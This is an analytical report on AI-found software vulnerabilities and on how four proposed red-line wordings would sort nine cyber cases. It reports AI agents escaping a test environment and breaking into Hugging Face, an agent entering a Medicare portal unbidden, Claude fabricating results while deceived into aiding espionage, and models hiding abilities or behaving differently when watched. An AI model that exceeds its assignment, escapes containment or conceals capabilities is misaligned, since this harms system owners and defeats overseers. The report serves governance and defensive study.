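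### What outsiders confirmed

Six security firms check findings for Anthropic. In the first 198 reports, reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time, and Anthropic relied on this figure when it claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. But in a larger check in May, of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and only 62.4% as high or critical, so the model overstated severity fairly often.

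By November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, or 94.2%. This rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines confirmed findings to include duplicates and flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix. The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without the firms' review.

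The most detailed criticism comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published that year. He found only 217 marked as fixed in the ledger, Anthropic's public list of findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported this lower number, but the dashboard's 629 is probably more accurate. Maintainers usually publish a vulnerability once they have a fix, so Garrity's own count of 442 suggests that the ledger is incomplete.

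Garrity also pointed to the number of duplicates in the ledger, which had jumped from two to well over a thousand in two months. Anthropic uses "duplicate" there for a finding that matches another of its own, so the jump does not support his conclusion that other people were finding the flaws first while Anthropic's reports waited. His evidence from curl is stronger. In October, Anthropic started a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, and curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, accepted six as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed nine.

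Attackers had used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities. VulnCheck presents this as a reason to doubt the danger, but it is a weak reason, because private reporting is meant to get flaws fixed before anyone can use them.

Mozilla provides the best evidence in Anthropic's favour. It fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* notes that Mozilla had published this result itself, and Mozilla has little reason to spend time fixing flaws that don't exist. The figure of more than 10,000 is the total found by Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders have not been able to check most of those findings.

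The security specialist Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos Preview is better than other companies' models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also objects that Anthropic withholds too many details and that almost nothing had been patched. Mozilla compared two Anthropic models, so its results don't show how Mythos Preview compares with other companies' models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did compare models from different companies. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. Those simulations test the ability to carry out an attack, and a model can do well on them without being the best at finding unknown flaws.

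### Whose computers were involved?

DARPA's contestants had the organisers' permission to test every program, and SQLite's code is free for anyone to copy and test. Both efforts stopped at the first stage in the six-stage table of an operation against a ministry's mail server. The systems proved that flaws existed by crashing copies of the programs, and other people's machines changed only when a maintainer chose to apply a patch.

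Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source programs was similar, since the model worked in a container with no internet connection. The company also studied some commercial programs offline, within the rules their makers had set for outside researchers. But Mythos Preview also wrote exploits, and Anthropic expected its partners to use the model for penetration testing, in which someone breaks into a system with the owner's permission. An AI agent could use the same techniques to break in without permission.

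Much also depends on containment, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after escaping a test environment.

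## When does finding a vulnerability become part of an attack?

Most existing rules treat a vulnerability as part of an attack only once someone uses it to enter a system without permission, or supplies it to someone they know will do so. Before then, the rules depend on who receives the information and why. A researcher who reports a flaw to the software's maker is helping its users, but one who sells the same description to a spyware company may need an export licence and may be committing a crime. AI systems do not change these tests, but they can find flaws much faster than people fix them, and one of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* campaign's examples depends on that difference.

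### One flaw and what can happen to it

Suppose the security company's agent studies its own copy of a mail-server program and finds a flaw that would let a stranger read everyone's messages. A foreign ministry runs the same program. The company, or anyone else who learns of the flaw, can report it, keep it secret, sell it or use it.

| Step | What changes for the ministry | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
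| Found | Nothing on its server, but an outsider knows a weakness | Hardly any, though a software licence may forbid taking the program apart |
| Shown to be real | Nothing, if the test runs on a copy | Computer-crime law, if the test runs on someone else's machine |
| Made into an exploit | Nothing yet, but a break-in is now much easier | Cybercrime treaties, if the purpose is criminal |
| Reported | It can become safe, once it installs a fix | A voluntary UN norm, and a legal duty for makers in China |
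| Kept | It stays exposed without knowing | An internal government review in the United States |
| Sold | A paying customer may have a way in | Export controls and the Pall Mall Process |
| Used | **An intruder enters** | Computer-crime law, and international law if a state is responsible |

Writing the exploit probably raises the ministry's risk more than any other step before the break-in, because an intruder then only has to run the code. Defenders write exploits too, because some vendors dismiss a vulnerability report until someone shows them that the flaw can be exploited.

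Discovery is harder to separate from intrusion when the software is a website, because outsiders usually cannot get their own copy to test. A researcher has to probe the owner's live system, which generally requires permission. Many companies give permission in advance through bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reports. OpenAI's agent had no permission to probe the Australian Medicare portal for flaws, and it seems to have found the weakness by getting in through it.

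### Reporting the flaw

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before the details become public. Under norm (j), one of the 11 voluntary UN norms, states should encourage this. A UN expert group said in 2021 that states could, among other things, protect researchers and penetration testers in law and curb the commercial trade in vulnerabilities. The experts counted "timely discovery" among the things that prevent harm, so a general ban on discovery would be hard to reconcile with the norm. But norm (j) does not oblige a government to report flaws its own agencies find.

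States reaffirmed the 11 norms in July 2025, in the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), but did not agree to do more about reporting. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that negotiators dropped or postponed a proposal to add norm (j) to their list of confidence-building measures, which are practical steps states take to reassure each other. The norms have since passed to the Global Mechanism, where states still disagree about whether to add binding rules, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*.

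Researchers also set their own deadlines, because a software maker under no pressure can leave a flaw unfixed for years. Google's Project Zero has normally given makers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. It will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). A shorter deadline leaves attackers less time to find the same flaw before users learn of it, but more flaws may become public before anyone has fixed them.

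The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports, in July. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it checks flaws that AI systems have found, removes duplicates and passes the results to software makers, and companies take part voluntarily. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government had promised too much, though they saw some use in helping organisations decide what to patch first.

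### When a government keeps it

The US government also looks for flaws to use. Through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, agencies decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence, police or military work. The government published a charter for the process in November 2017, according to Security Today's *Trump Administration Releases VEP Charter to Increase Transparency* (2017). The National Security Council oversees the process. Agencies consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it would be for operations. The charter sets a presumption that disclosure is usually in the national interest and requires officials to reconsider withheld flaws every year.

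Outsiders cannot tell how often agencies follow that presumption. A short government report that became public in early 2025 put the number of flaws disclosed through the process in 2023 at 39 but omitted how many the agencies kept. Agencies may also keep a flaw out of the process if they obtained it under an agreement that forbids disclosure. This is a large gap, because a government can avoid the review by buying flaws under such agreements.

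The best-known failure began before the charter. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years, along with an exploit for it called EternalBlue, and told Microsoft only after learning that the exploit had probably been stolen. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world. The fix had been available for two months by then, so slow patching was to blame as well as secrecy.

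Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that AI will discover so many flaws that the American process for deciding whether to disclose them needs to change. The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on nobody else finding it. Two American studies from 2017 estimated that other people rediscover between 6% and 20% of vulnerabilities within a year. If many organisations now run similar models over the same code, the rate is probably higher, which makes a secret flaw less useful to its holder and more dangerous to everyone else. IT Brief New Zealand (2026) concludes that attackers who expect others to find their flaw will use it sooner.

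### China's two-day rule

Since September 2021, by contrast, China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products have required makers to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules encourage researchers to report flaws but do not require them to. Researchers generally may not publish details before a fix exists, and they may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or individual except the maker.

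Encouragement can be fairly forceful. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free program built into many other programs, and followed ordinary coordinated disclosure by reporting the flaw to the American foundation that maintains Log4j. The following month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the ministry about the flaw promptly.

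*Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, provides good evidence that Chinese intelligence can see the reports. It traces how the ministry shares them with other bodies, including a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The evidence that spies use the reports is weaker. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the reporting rule had probably contributed to Chinese state groups using more zero-days, but it based this on timing and did not trace a reported flaw to a particular intrusion. Chinese groups also had other sources of zero-days, since they were using four against Microsoft Exchange months before the rule took effect.

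The European Union introduced a reporting duty of its own on 11 September 2026, under the Cyber Resilience Act. Makers must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. This duty applies to vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. The Chinese rule also covers flaws nobody outside the company knows about, which are worth much more to an intelligence service.

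### Selling it across a border

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states, including the United States and Russia but not China, on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. In 2013 its members added tools for "intrusion software", which they defined as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections to extract or change data or to run outside instructions. The definition covers theft and tampering alike. The controls apply to the products that create, deliver or command intrusion software and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not to the intrusion software itself.

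Security researchers objected that this could make them apply for a licence before describing a flaw to a foreign software company. After the US government withdrew its first attempt to implement the controls, the members rewrote them in December 2017. The controls on technical knowledge now exempt "vulnerability disclosure", which means sharing a flaw with those responsible for fixing it, or for coordinating the fix, so that they can resolve it. The exemption does not cover sending the same information to a broker.

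The controls remain in force, and the United States has applied its version since 2022, but they fit AI poorly. They cover only programs "specially designed or modified" for intrusion, whereas Anthropic's Mythos Preview became good at writing exploits without specific training for it. The wording might more easily cover a model built for offensive security, such as the one *Policy Pulse* reported that OpenAI had released in August 2026. Software that anyone may download is exempt, which would include the systems DARPA had its contestants publish. New controls need every member's agreement, which has been hard to get since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

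Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with the same market by voluntary means. Its founding declaration, reproduced in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), covers commercial hacking tools and services, and counts "developers or sellers of vulnerabilities and exploits" among the companies concerned. The participants expressly excluded bug bounties and security testing from their definition of the exploit market. They accepted that some intrusion tools have legitimate uses, and asked for accountability, precision, oversight and transparency rather than trying to abolish the market.

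More than 20 states endorsed a voluntary code of practice for governments in April 2025. Neither China nor Russia joined the 2024 declaration, and neither did Israel, where several of the best-known spyware companies began. The declaration also covers "similar high-end capabilities developed by other companies", so it might apply to an AI company that sold access to a model able to break into computers, but it does not apply to an intelligence service that builds its own agent.

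### Is discovery dangerous when nobody uses it?

The case for restricting discovery begins with how slowly companies patch flaws. The median time they took to patch critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). A researcher at the security company Dream told Axios that his team had seen an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public.

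Publishing a fix can help attackers. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to see which lines changed and work out what was wrong. Specialists call a flaw that already has a fix an n-day. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The analysts thought n-days accounted for most of the growth, and that attackers might be using AI to study patches and announcements. Zero-day exploitation rose more slowly, from eight cases a month to 11, though Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) notes that it reached 22 in August.

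One of Google's cases shows how defensive work can end in theft. An AI research agent from Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. Within four days of the flaw's publication, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and five more followed within the week. They copied data and installed malware. It is not known whether they would have found the flaw anyway.

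Finally, a model that can find a flaw may also be able to exploit it, so sharing it with defenders, or letting someone steal it, can give attackers both abilities. This is a stronger reason to control access to such models, as Anthropic did at first, than to stop a trusted company from running one on its own code.

Opponents of a ban reply that the flaw exists whether or not anyone looks for it. A ban would bind companies that report what they find and would do little to stop those who search in secret. In May 2026, Google reported with high confidence that hackers had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day that bypassed two-factor authentication, according to Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026). Attackers also leave most published flaws alone. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, although it can count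 only the intrusions that somebody noticed.

The reply is the stronger argument against a general ban, but its strength depends on how likely attackers are to find the same flaws themselves. If they would never have found a particular flaw, reporting it exposes people who patch slowly to a new danger. As capable models spread, attackers become more likely to find any given flaw, and finding it first becomes more valuable to defenders.

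### What would "outpaces defensive patching cycles" mean?

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* campaign's example about zero-days covers "discovery and exploitation that systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". This more naturally means both discovery and exploitation are required, because the two nouns share a singular verb, "outpaces", as though they were one activity, and because the example appears under a ban on releasing "cyberoffensive agents" without control. On that reading, a company that only finds and reports flaws would not cross the red line.

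That reading leaves unclear whether "exploitation" requires breaking into someone's computer or only writing an exploit and testing it in a laboratory. If laboratory work is enough, Anthropic's researchers engaged in exploitation when they had Mythos Preview attack copies of Firefox.

If only real break-ins count, the comparison with patching adds little, because a zero-day has no fix by definition and anyone who exploits one has outpaced the patch. The word "systematically" would have to separate a forbidden pattern from a single case, and the campaign doesn't say how many cases make a pattern. The example would also miss the n-days that Google says account for most of the recent growth, including any exploit that attackers build from a published fix in nine hours.

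Nobody has the data to measure the pace. An AI company knows how many flaws its model has found, maintainers know how many they have fixed, and only users know when they installed the fix. Attackers do not publish their figures. Google's analysts warn that public records undercount AI discoveries, because the records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix their own services without creating a record. An international body could collect data from companies that cooperate, but the data would omit intelligence services that report nothing.

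### An invented backlog

In a made-up example, a company's AI tool reports 1,000 genuine flaws to open-source projects each month, and the maintainers can fix 200 a month. After a year, 9,600 of the 12,000 reported flaws remain unfixed. If the company then switched the tool off, the maintainers would need another four years to fix the rest.

The company is finding flaws five times as fast as maintainers fix them, but its tool has never entered anyone's system or written an exploit. The company has not crossed a red line that requires exploitation, but it has clearly crossed one for which discovery is enough, even though users have 2,400 fewer flaws than they would without the tool.

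Disclosure deadlines make the backlog more dangerous. If maintainers fix the oldest flaws first, 400 of the first month's 1,000 will still be open after 90 days, when the company would normally publish the details. With a 30-day deadline, 800 would be open. If the company made exceptions, its private list of unfixed flaws would keep growing, and anyone who stole it would have thousands of zero-days.

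The raw count can also exaggerate the danger. If 150 of each month's flaws are serious, maintainers can fix all of those and 50 others, leaving only minor flaws in the backlog. An intruder can sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious one, but 9,600 minor flaws are still a much smaller problem than 9,600 serious ones.

Software maintainers have described this kind of burden. The curl project ended its bug bounty in January 2026, after its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, found that fewer than 5% of the previous year's reports described real vulnerabilities, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. He put much of the blame on worthless reports written with AI. In late 2025, FFmpeg's developers complained that Google had used AI to find a flaw in code for playing video from a 1995 computer game and then left volunteers to fix it.

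Vulnerability reports have improved, but handling them is still a burden on maintainers. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, wrote in spring 2026 that the kernel's security team was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Most of the recent reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

The company in the example could help by sending a tested patch with each report or paying people to review the fixes. A rule based only on the ratio of discoveries to fixes would reward the company just as much for running the tool less often. If the ratio used reported flaws instead of discovered ones, because reports are easier to count, the company could also comply by reporting 200 a month and keeping the other 800 to itself.

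## How would different wordings of the red line sort the same cases?

The four wordings would sort the nine cases very differently. Only the AI Cyber Challenge and Google's Big Sleep fall outside all four, and no case falls inside all four. GTG-1002, the one well-documented case of AI espionage, is not clearly inside any of them. The results depend heavily on short phrases such as "able to" and "on its own initiative".

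### The four wordings

- **Harm-based:** No AI system may be "able to" carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". This is the rule in the 2024 Beijing statement from IDAIS.
- **Access-based:** No AI system may enter a computer without authorisation on its own initiative.
- **Capability-based:** No AI system may be able to find and exploit zero-days in hardened (well-defended) targets without human help.
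- **Mixed:** No AI system may autonomously enter a computer without authorisation if it causes damage, spreads without control or prepares to disrupt essential services. Looking for flaws in code that one is allowed to test is exempt.

Two published texts contain wording close to the access-based version. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, asked the US Senate to make developers prove that their systems will not infiltrate other computers. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by a group that included Russell, lists "No breaking into computer systems" among nine possible red lines, though the group stressed that listing a red line did not mean advocating it. Neither text includes the important qualifier "on its own initiative".

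The capability-based wording follows the first half of OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI uses the threshold to trigger safeguards, but the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* points out that OpenAI's framework also requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. This requirement amounts to a conditional ban.

The mixed wording was made up for comparison and borrows parts from published proposals. The seven "red flags" that interface proposed for state cyber operations include pre-positioning for physical disruption and losing operational control, but they apply whether or not a state uses AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes two proposals that concern AI. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other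 country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a red line against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, and protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

### Nine cases

Three of the cases are invented. In each, a state's officers give an AI agent one order and approve nothing afterwards. One agent copies a foreign ministry's email. Another gains hidden access to a power company's control network but doesn't use it. The third wipes a large company's data, causing the company a $500 million loss. All three agents get in with stolen passwords, and none can find or exploit a zero-day.

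| Case | Harm-based | Access-based | Capability-based | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Big Sleep | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Mythos Preview, restricted access | Unclear | Outside | **Inside** | Outside |
| GTG-1002 | Unclear | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Unclear | **Inside** | Outside | **Inside** |
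| Medicare portal | Outside | **Inside** | Outside | Outside |
| Ministry's email (invented) | Unclear | Unclear | Outside | Outside |
| Dormant access in a power grid (invented) | Unclear | Unclear | Outside | **Inside** |
| Wiped data (invented) | **Inside** | Unclear | Outside | **Inside** |

Ordinary destructive malware such as NotPetya would fall outside all four wordings, because it follows fixed instructions and is not an AI system.

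### Does "able to" cover a system that has done no harm?

On its plain meaning, the Beijing statement's red line on cyberattacks covers capability, because it says that no AI system should be "able to" carry them out. The red line on power seeking says instead that no AI system should "take actions" to increase its influence unduly. The drafters could have prohibited conduct in both places, so the difference is probably deliberate. They also wanted to prevent both the development and the deployment of systems that breach the red lines. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds the same emphasis in the wider international debate, where developers are largely expected to show before release that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

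No one has reported that OpenAI's agents caused serious financial loss in the Hugging Face intrusion, so a rule limited to losses that had already happened would probably not cover them. But agents that can get out of a closed test and run commands on dozens of another company's servers could probably have wiped some of those servers too. Under the plain meaning of "able to", an inspector could have acted on the escape alone, before the agents had harmed anyone.

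The case is still unclear because OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test. The statement does not specify whether a system is "able to" do something that its safeguards normally prevent. Ability without safeguards seems the better measure for a rule meant to hold in all circumstances, since users sometimes get around safeguards and thieves can remove them from a stolen model.

The case of Mythos Preview depends on the same choice. Anthropic restricted who could use the model, but this did not change what it could do. The model had completed both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-stage attacks, and the harm-based wording probably covers it. If so, that wording would also forbid the models that security firms use for authorised penetration testing, and in practice it would be close to the capability-based wording.

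GTG-1002 probably falls outside this wording. People approved the main steps, and Claude invented results often enough that Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The Medicare intrusion also falls outside it on the known facts, because getting into a poorly protected statistics portal is not evidence that an agent could cause serious losses.

The red line probably covers the agent in the power grid, because an agent that can cut off a region's electricity can cause serious losses whether or not it ever does. This is the most dangerous case in the table to leave out, and its coverage depends entirely on the words "able to". If negotiators instead banned only the execution of such attacks, the agent could legally stay in the grid until its operators used it.

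### When is a data theft a "serious financial loss"?

Copying data can cost victims a lot of money without changing anything on their computers. Suppose the ministry hopes to buy gas from abroad for $2 billion a year, and its email shows that it would pay up to $2.2 billion. A seller who has read the email can hold out for the higher price. Over a ten-year contract, the theft costs the ministry's country $2 billion, four times what the wiped data cost the company.

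A harm-based line therefore covers some espionage. It would exclude this theft only if "cyberattack" meant disruption alone, and the Beijing statement does not say so. The EU already treated theft as a cyberattack in its Cloud Hopper sanctions.

However, the line would cover espionage unevenly. A government might care much more about stolen email on a disputed border than about stolen email on a gas contract, but only the gas contract email has a price. "Equivalent harm" could cover the theft of a list of informants if the thief's government then killed them. It is harder to say what would make a lost diplomatic advantage equivalent to a sum of money.

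The negotiators would also have to decide whose losses to add together. An agent that takes $25,000 worth of trade secrets from each of 20,000 small firms causes $500 million in losses, as much as the agent that wiped the large company's data. If the rule counted each victim's losses separately, it might not cover the campaign at all. Clean-up costs are a similar problem because they can make almost any intrusion into a large network expensive, even if the intruder took nothing of value.

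An inspector would have trouble applying the test to espionage in any case. Victims of a wiped database can show what it cost them, but the ministry in the example may never learn why the seller refused to lower the price. Before a model's release, an inspector can watch it attack a simulated network but would have to estimate the financial losses the same attack would cause on a real one.

### Whose initiative was the break-in?

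The access-based wording clearly covers the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions, because nobody had told the agents to enter those systems. It does not cover GTG-1002, in which people chose the targets and approved breaking into them.

The invented agents fall between these cases. Their officers did not choose the machine, the password or the moment of entry, which is an argument for counting the break-ins as the agents' own initiative. But an order to obtain a ministry's secret email is in practice an order to break in, and "initiative" usually refers to who started something. On the better reading, then, this wording does not cover any of the three agents, including the one that wiped the company's data. That result would be hard to defend, because the rule would permit deliberate destruction while forbidding the minor accident at Medicare.

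Removing "on its own initiative" reverses these results. The World Economic Forum group distinguishes harmful uses of AI by people from behaviours that an AI system must avoid even when a person asks for them, and it puts breaking into computers in the second category. Under that wording, the red line covers GTG-1002, all three invented agents, and any spying in which an AI system breaks in, whichever government ordered it. The group allowed a possible exception for military systems in its red line on physical attacks, but not in the one on break-ins. The red line on break-ins would still not cover an AI system that flooded hospitals' websites with traffic.

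The penalty for crossing a red line also matters. Russell wanted systems that cross such a line to be terminated at once and removed from the market. In the GTG-1002 case, that would have meant withdrawing Claude, a general-purpose model, because spies had deceived it into helping them.

The World Economic Forum group also said a good red line should be clear, obviously justified by severe harm, and universal. The shorter access-based wording does well on clarity, since a computer's owner has usually either given permission or not. It does worse on the other two, because the Medicare intrusion did little harm and many governments routinely break into foreign computers.

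Some unauthorised entry is useful, such as the FBI's court-ordered removal of web shells after the Exchange intrusions. An AI system could do this for many thousands of machines whose owners had not noticed the problem, but either version of the access-based wording might forbid it. Negotiators could count a court order as authorisation, but they would then have to explain why an intelligence service's warrant should not count as well.

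Inspectors can see an intrusion in the victim's logs, but they need the operator's records to find out whose idea it was. They can also test a model in advance. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* describes a test modelled on the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI checked whether its models stayed within their assignment. GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work that OpenAI released to vetted customers in November 2026, went beyond its assignment in less than 1% of trials, compared with about 5% for its predecessor.

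Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports that, in a test with decoy systems and no explicit safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber broke into the decoys in 0.07% of cases and the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol in 49.5%. With safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell to zero. The tests were OpenAI's own, and the company is still concerned that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Even a rate of 0.07% would mean about 70 break-ins in 100,000 such tasks. A ban that holds in all circumstances allows no failures, so either the negotiators would have to tolerate a small failure rate or nobody could honestly certify a capable model.

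### What would a ban on exploiting zero-days catch?

The capability-based wording covers Mythos Preview, and it would also cover GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, both of which OpenAI rates Critical. It excludes Big Sleep and the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge because, on the published evidence, they found flaws without turning them into working exploits.

The Hugging Face intrusion also falls outside this wording, which is a serious weakness. OpenAI has said that Astra took no part in it, according to IT Brief New Zealand, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also treats the intrusion and Astra's abilities as two separate developments. By OpenAI's own ratings, models below the line carried out the largest known break-in that no person had ordered. All three invented agents also fall outside, since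 an agent with a stolen password doesn't need a zero-day. A government could use such an agent to wipe a hospital's records without breaking the ban.

The ban would stop a good deal of defensive work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. OpenAI also sent 304 critical findings, with proposed patches, to the maintainers of Linux. The same model helped to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, which is an understandable reason to want a ban. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders should get advanced AI during a "defender's window", before offensive abilities spread widely. OpenAI benefits from this argument because it supplies such models, but Mozilla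 has begun releasing fixes for the Firefox flaws, which is evidence of the defensive benefit beyond OpenAI's own claims.

Compliance with this wording is the easiest of the four to check before release. An inspector gives the model well-defended programs in a sealed laboratory and checks whether its exploits work. The inspector doesn't need to find a victim, estimate a loss or establish who had the idea. According to The Future Society, participants at the Athens Roundtable strongly supported independent testing before deployment. They also wanted tamper-proof records of a system's abilities and limits, so that a company could not change a model after it had passed.

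Two inspectors could still disagree about what counts as "hardened". Atom Heart Magazine reports that in one set of tests GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of 288 challenges but none of the 15 hardest, and that it could not defeat fully hardened targets. OpenAI took the cautious option and still rated it Critical, but another company with the same results might have concluded that its model fell short of that rating.

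Negotiators could not solve this by referring to a company's own threshold, because the company can change it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began revising its framework after Astra came close to the Critical level. An agreement would need its own list of targets and someone to keep it up to date. The Athens participants also warned that some models behave differently when watched, and a model that hid its abilities in the laboratory would pass. An intelligence service could also decline to hand over its models.

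### How well does the mixed wording work?

The mixed wording most closely fits the arguments for restricting only some kinds of spying. It allows the agent that reads the ministry's email and forbids the ones that wipe data or wait in the power grid. It also forbids the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents spread to further services while their operator did not know what they were doing. It does not cover the Medicare intrusion, since the agent did no damage and did not keep its access.

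GTG-1002 falls outside the red line mainly because people approved each major step. The group kept hidden access to at least one system, but Anthropic did not report that the group meant to use it to disrupt an essential service. Evidence of that intent would make the case much closer.

The wording permits covert theft on an enormous scale. An intelligence service could send a well-controlled agent into every foreign ministry and thousands of companies without crossing the line. Negotiators could add a limit on the number of targets, but a victim that finds one intrusion cannot count the others.

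The wording would also stop an AI system from shutting down a ransomware gang's servers on its own, because doing so would damage the servers. This is a fairly small drawback, since a person can still approve the operation, but the gang may have moved its servers by the time someone does.

Inspectors can usually see damage, and they can usually see uncontrolled spread once several victims compare records. Preparation for an attack is much harder to tell from spying. One solution is to presume preparation whenever an AI agent keeps access to an essential service's control network, whatever its operator claims. This would catch some agents that were only spying, but it would give inspectors something to observe.

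A Lawfare commentary expresses doubt that interface's red flags will change what states do, because the people who plan cyber operations care little about norms. It accepts that governments care about political consequences and retaliation. A presumption might therefore help, because a victim could accuse another state of crossing the line without proving what its spies intended.

Autonomy is the hardest element to check. Jiang wants the United States and China to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Even with a shared definition, a state could evade the rule by having an officer approve everything the agent proposes. The Athens participants called this "rubber-stamping" and thought it would always be difficult to verify. If an officer approved 500 intrusions in an hour, or about one every seven seconds,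 the log would contain a human approval for each, and only the timing would suggest that nobody read the requests. An inspector from another country would probably never see the log.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) tries to score human control and shows how uncertain such judgments are. It describes an invented defensive system with a kill switch, logged actions and regular review by legislators. The paper rates the system as having enough human control for use against partly civilian targets but not wholly civilian ones, while three independent raters all placed it below the required level. The raters had a full description of the system, far more information than a victim has after a break-in.

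Negotiators could avoid the problem by dropping "autonomously" and forbidding any use of AI in the prohibited intrusions. An inspector would then only have to show that an AI system took part. But states would give up much more, because their human operators could no longer use AI even to help write code for such operations.
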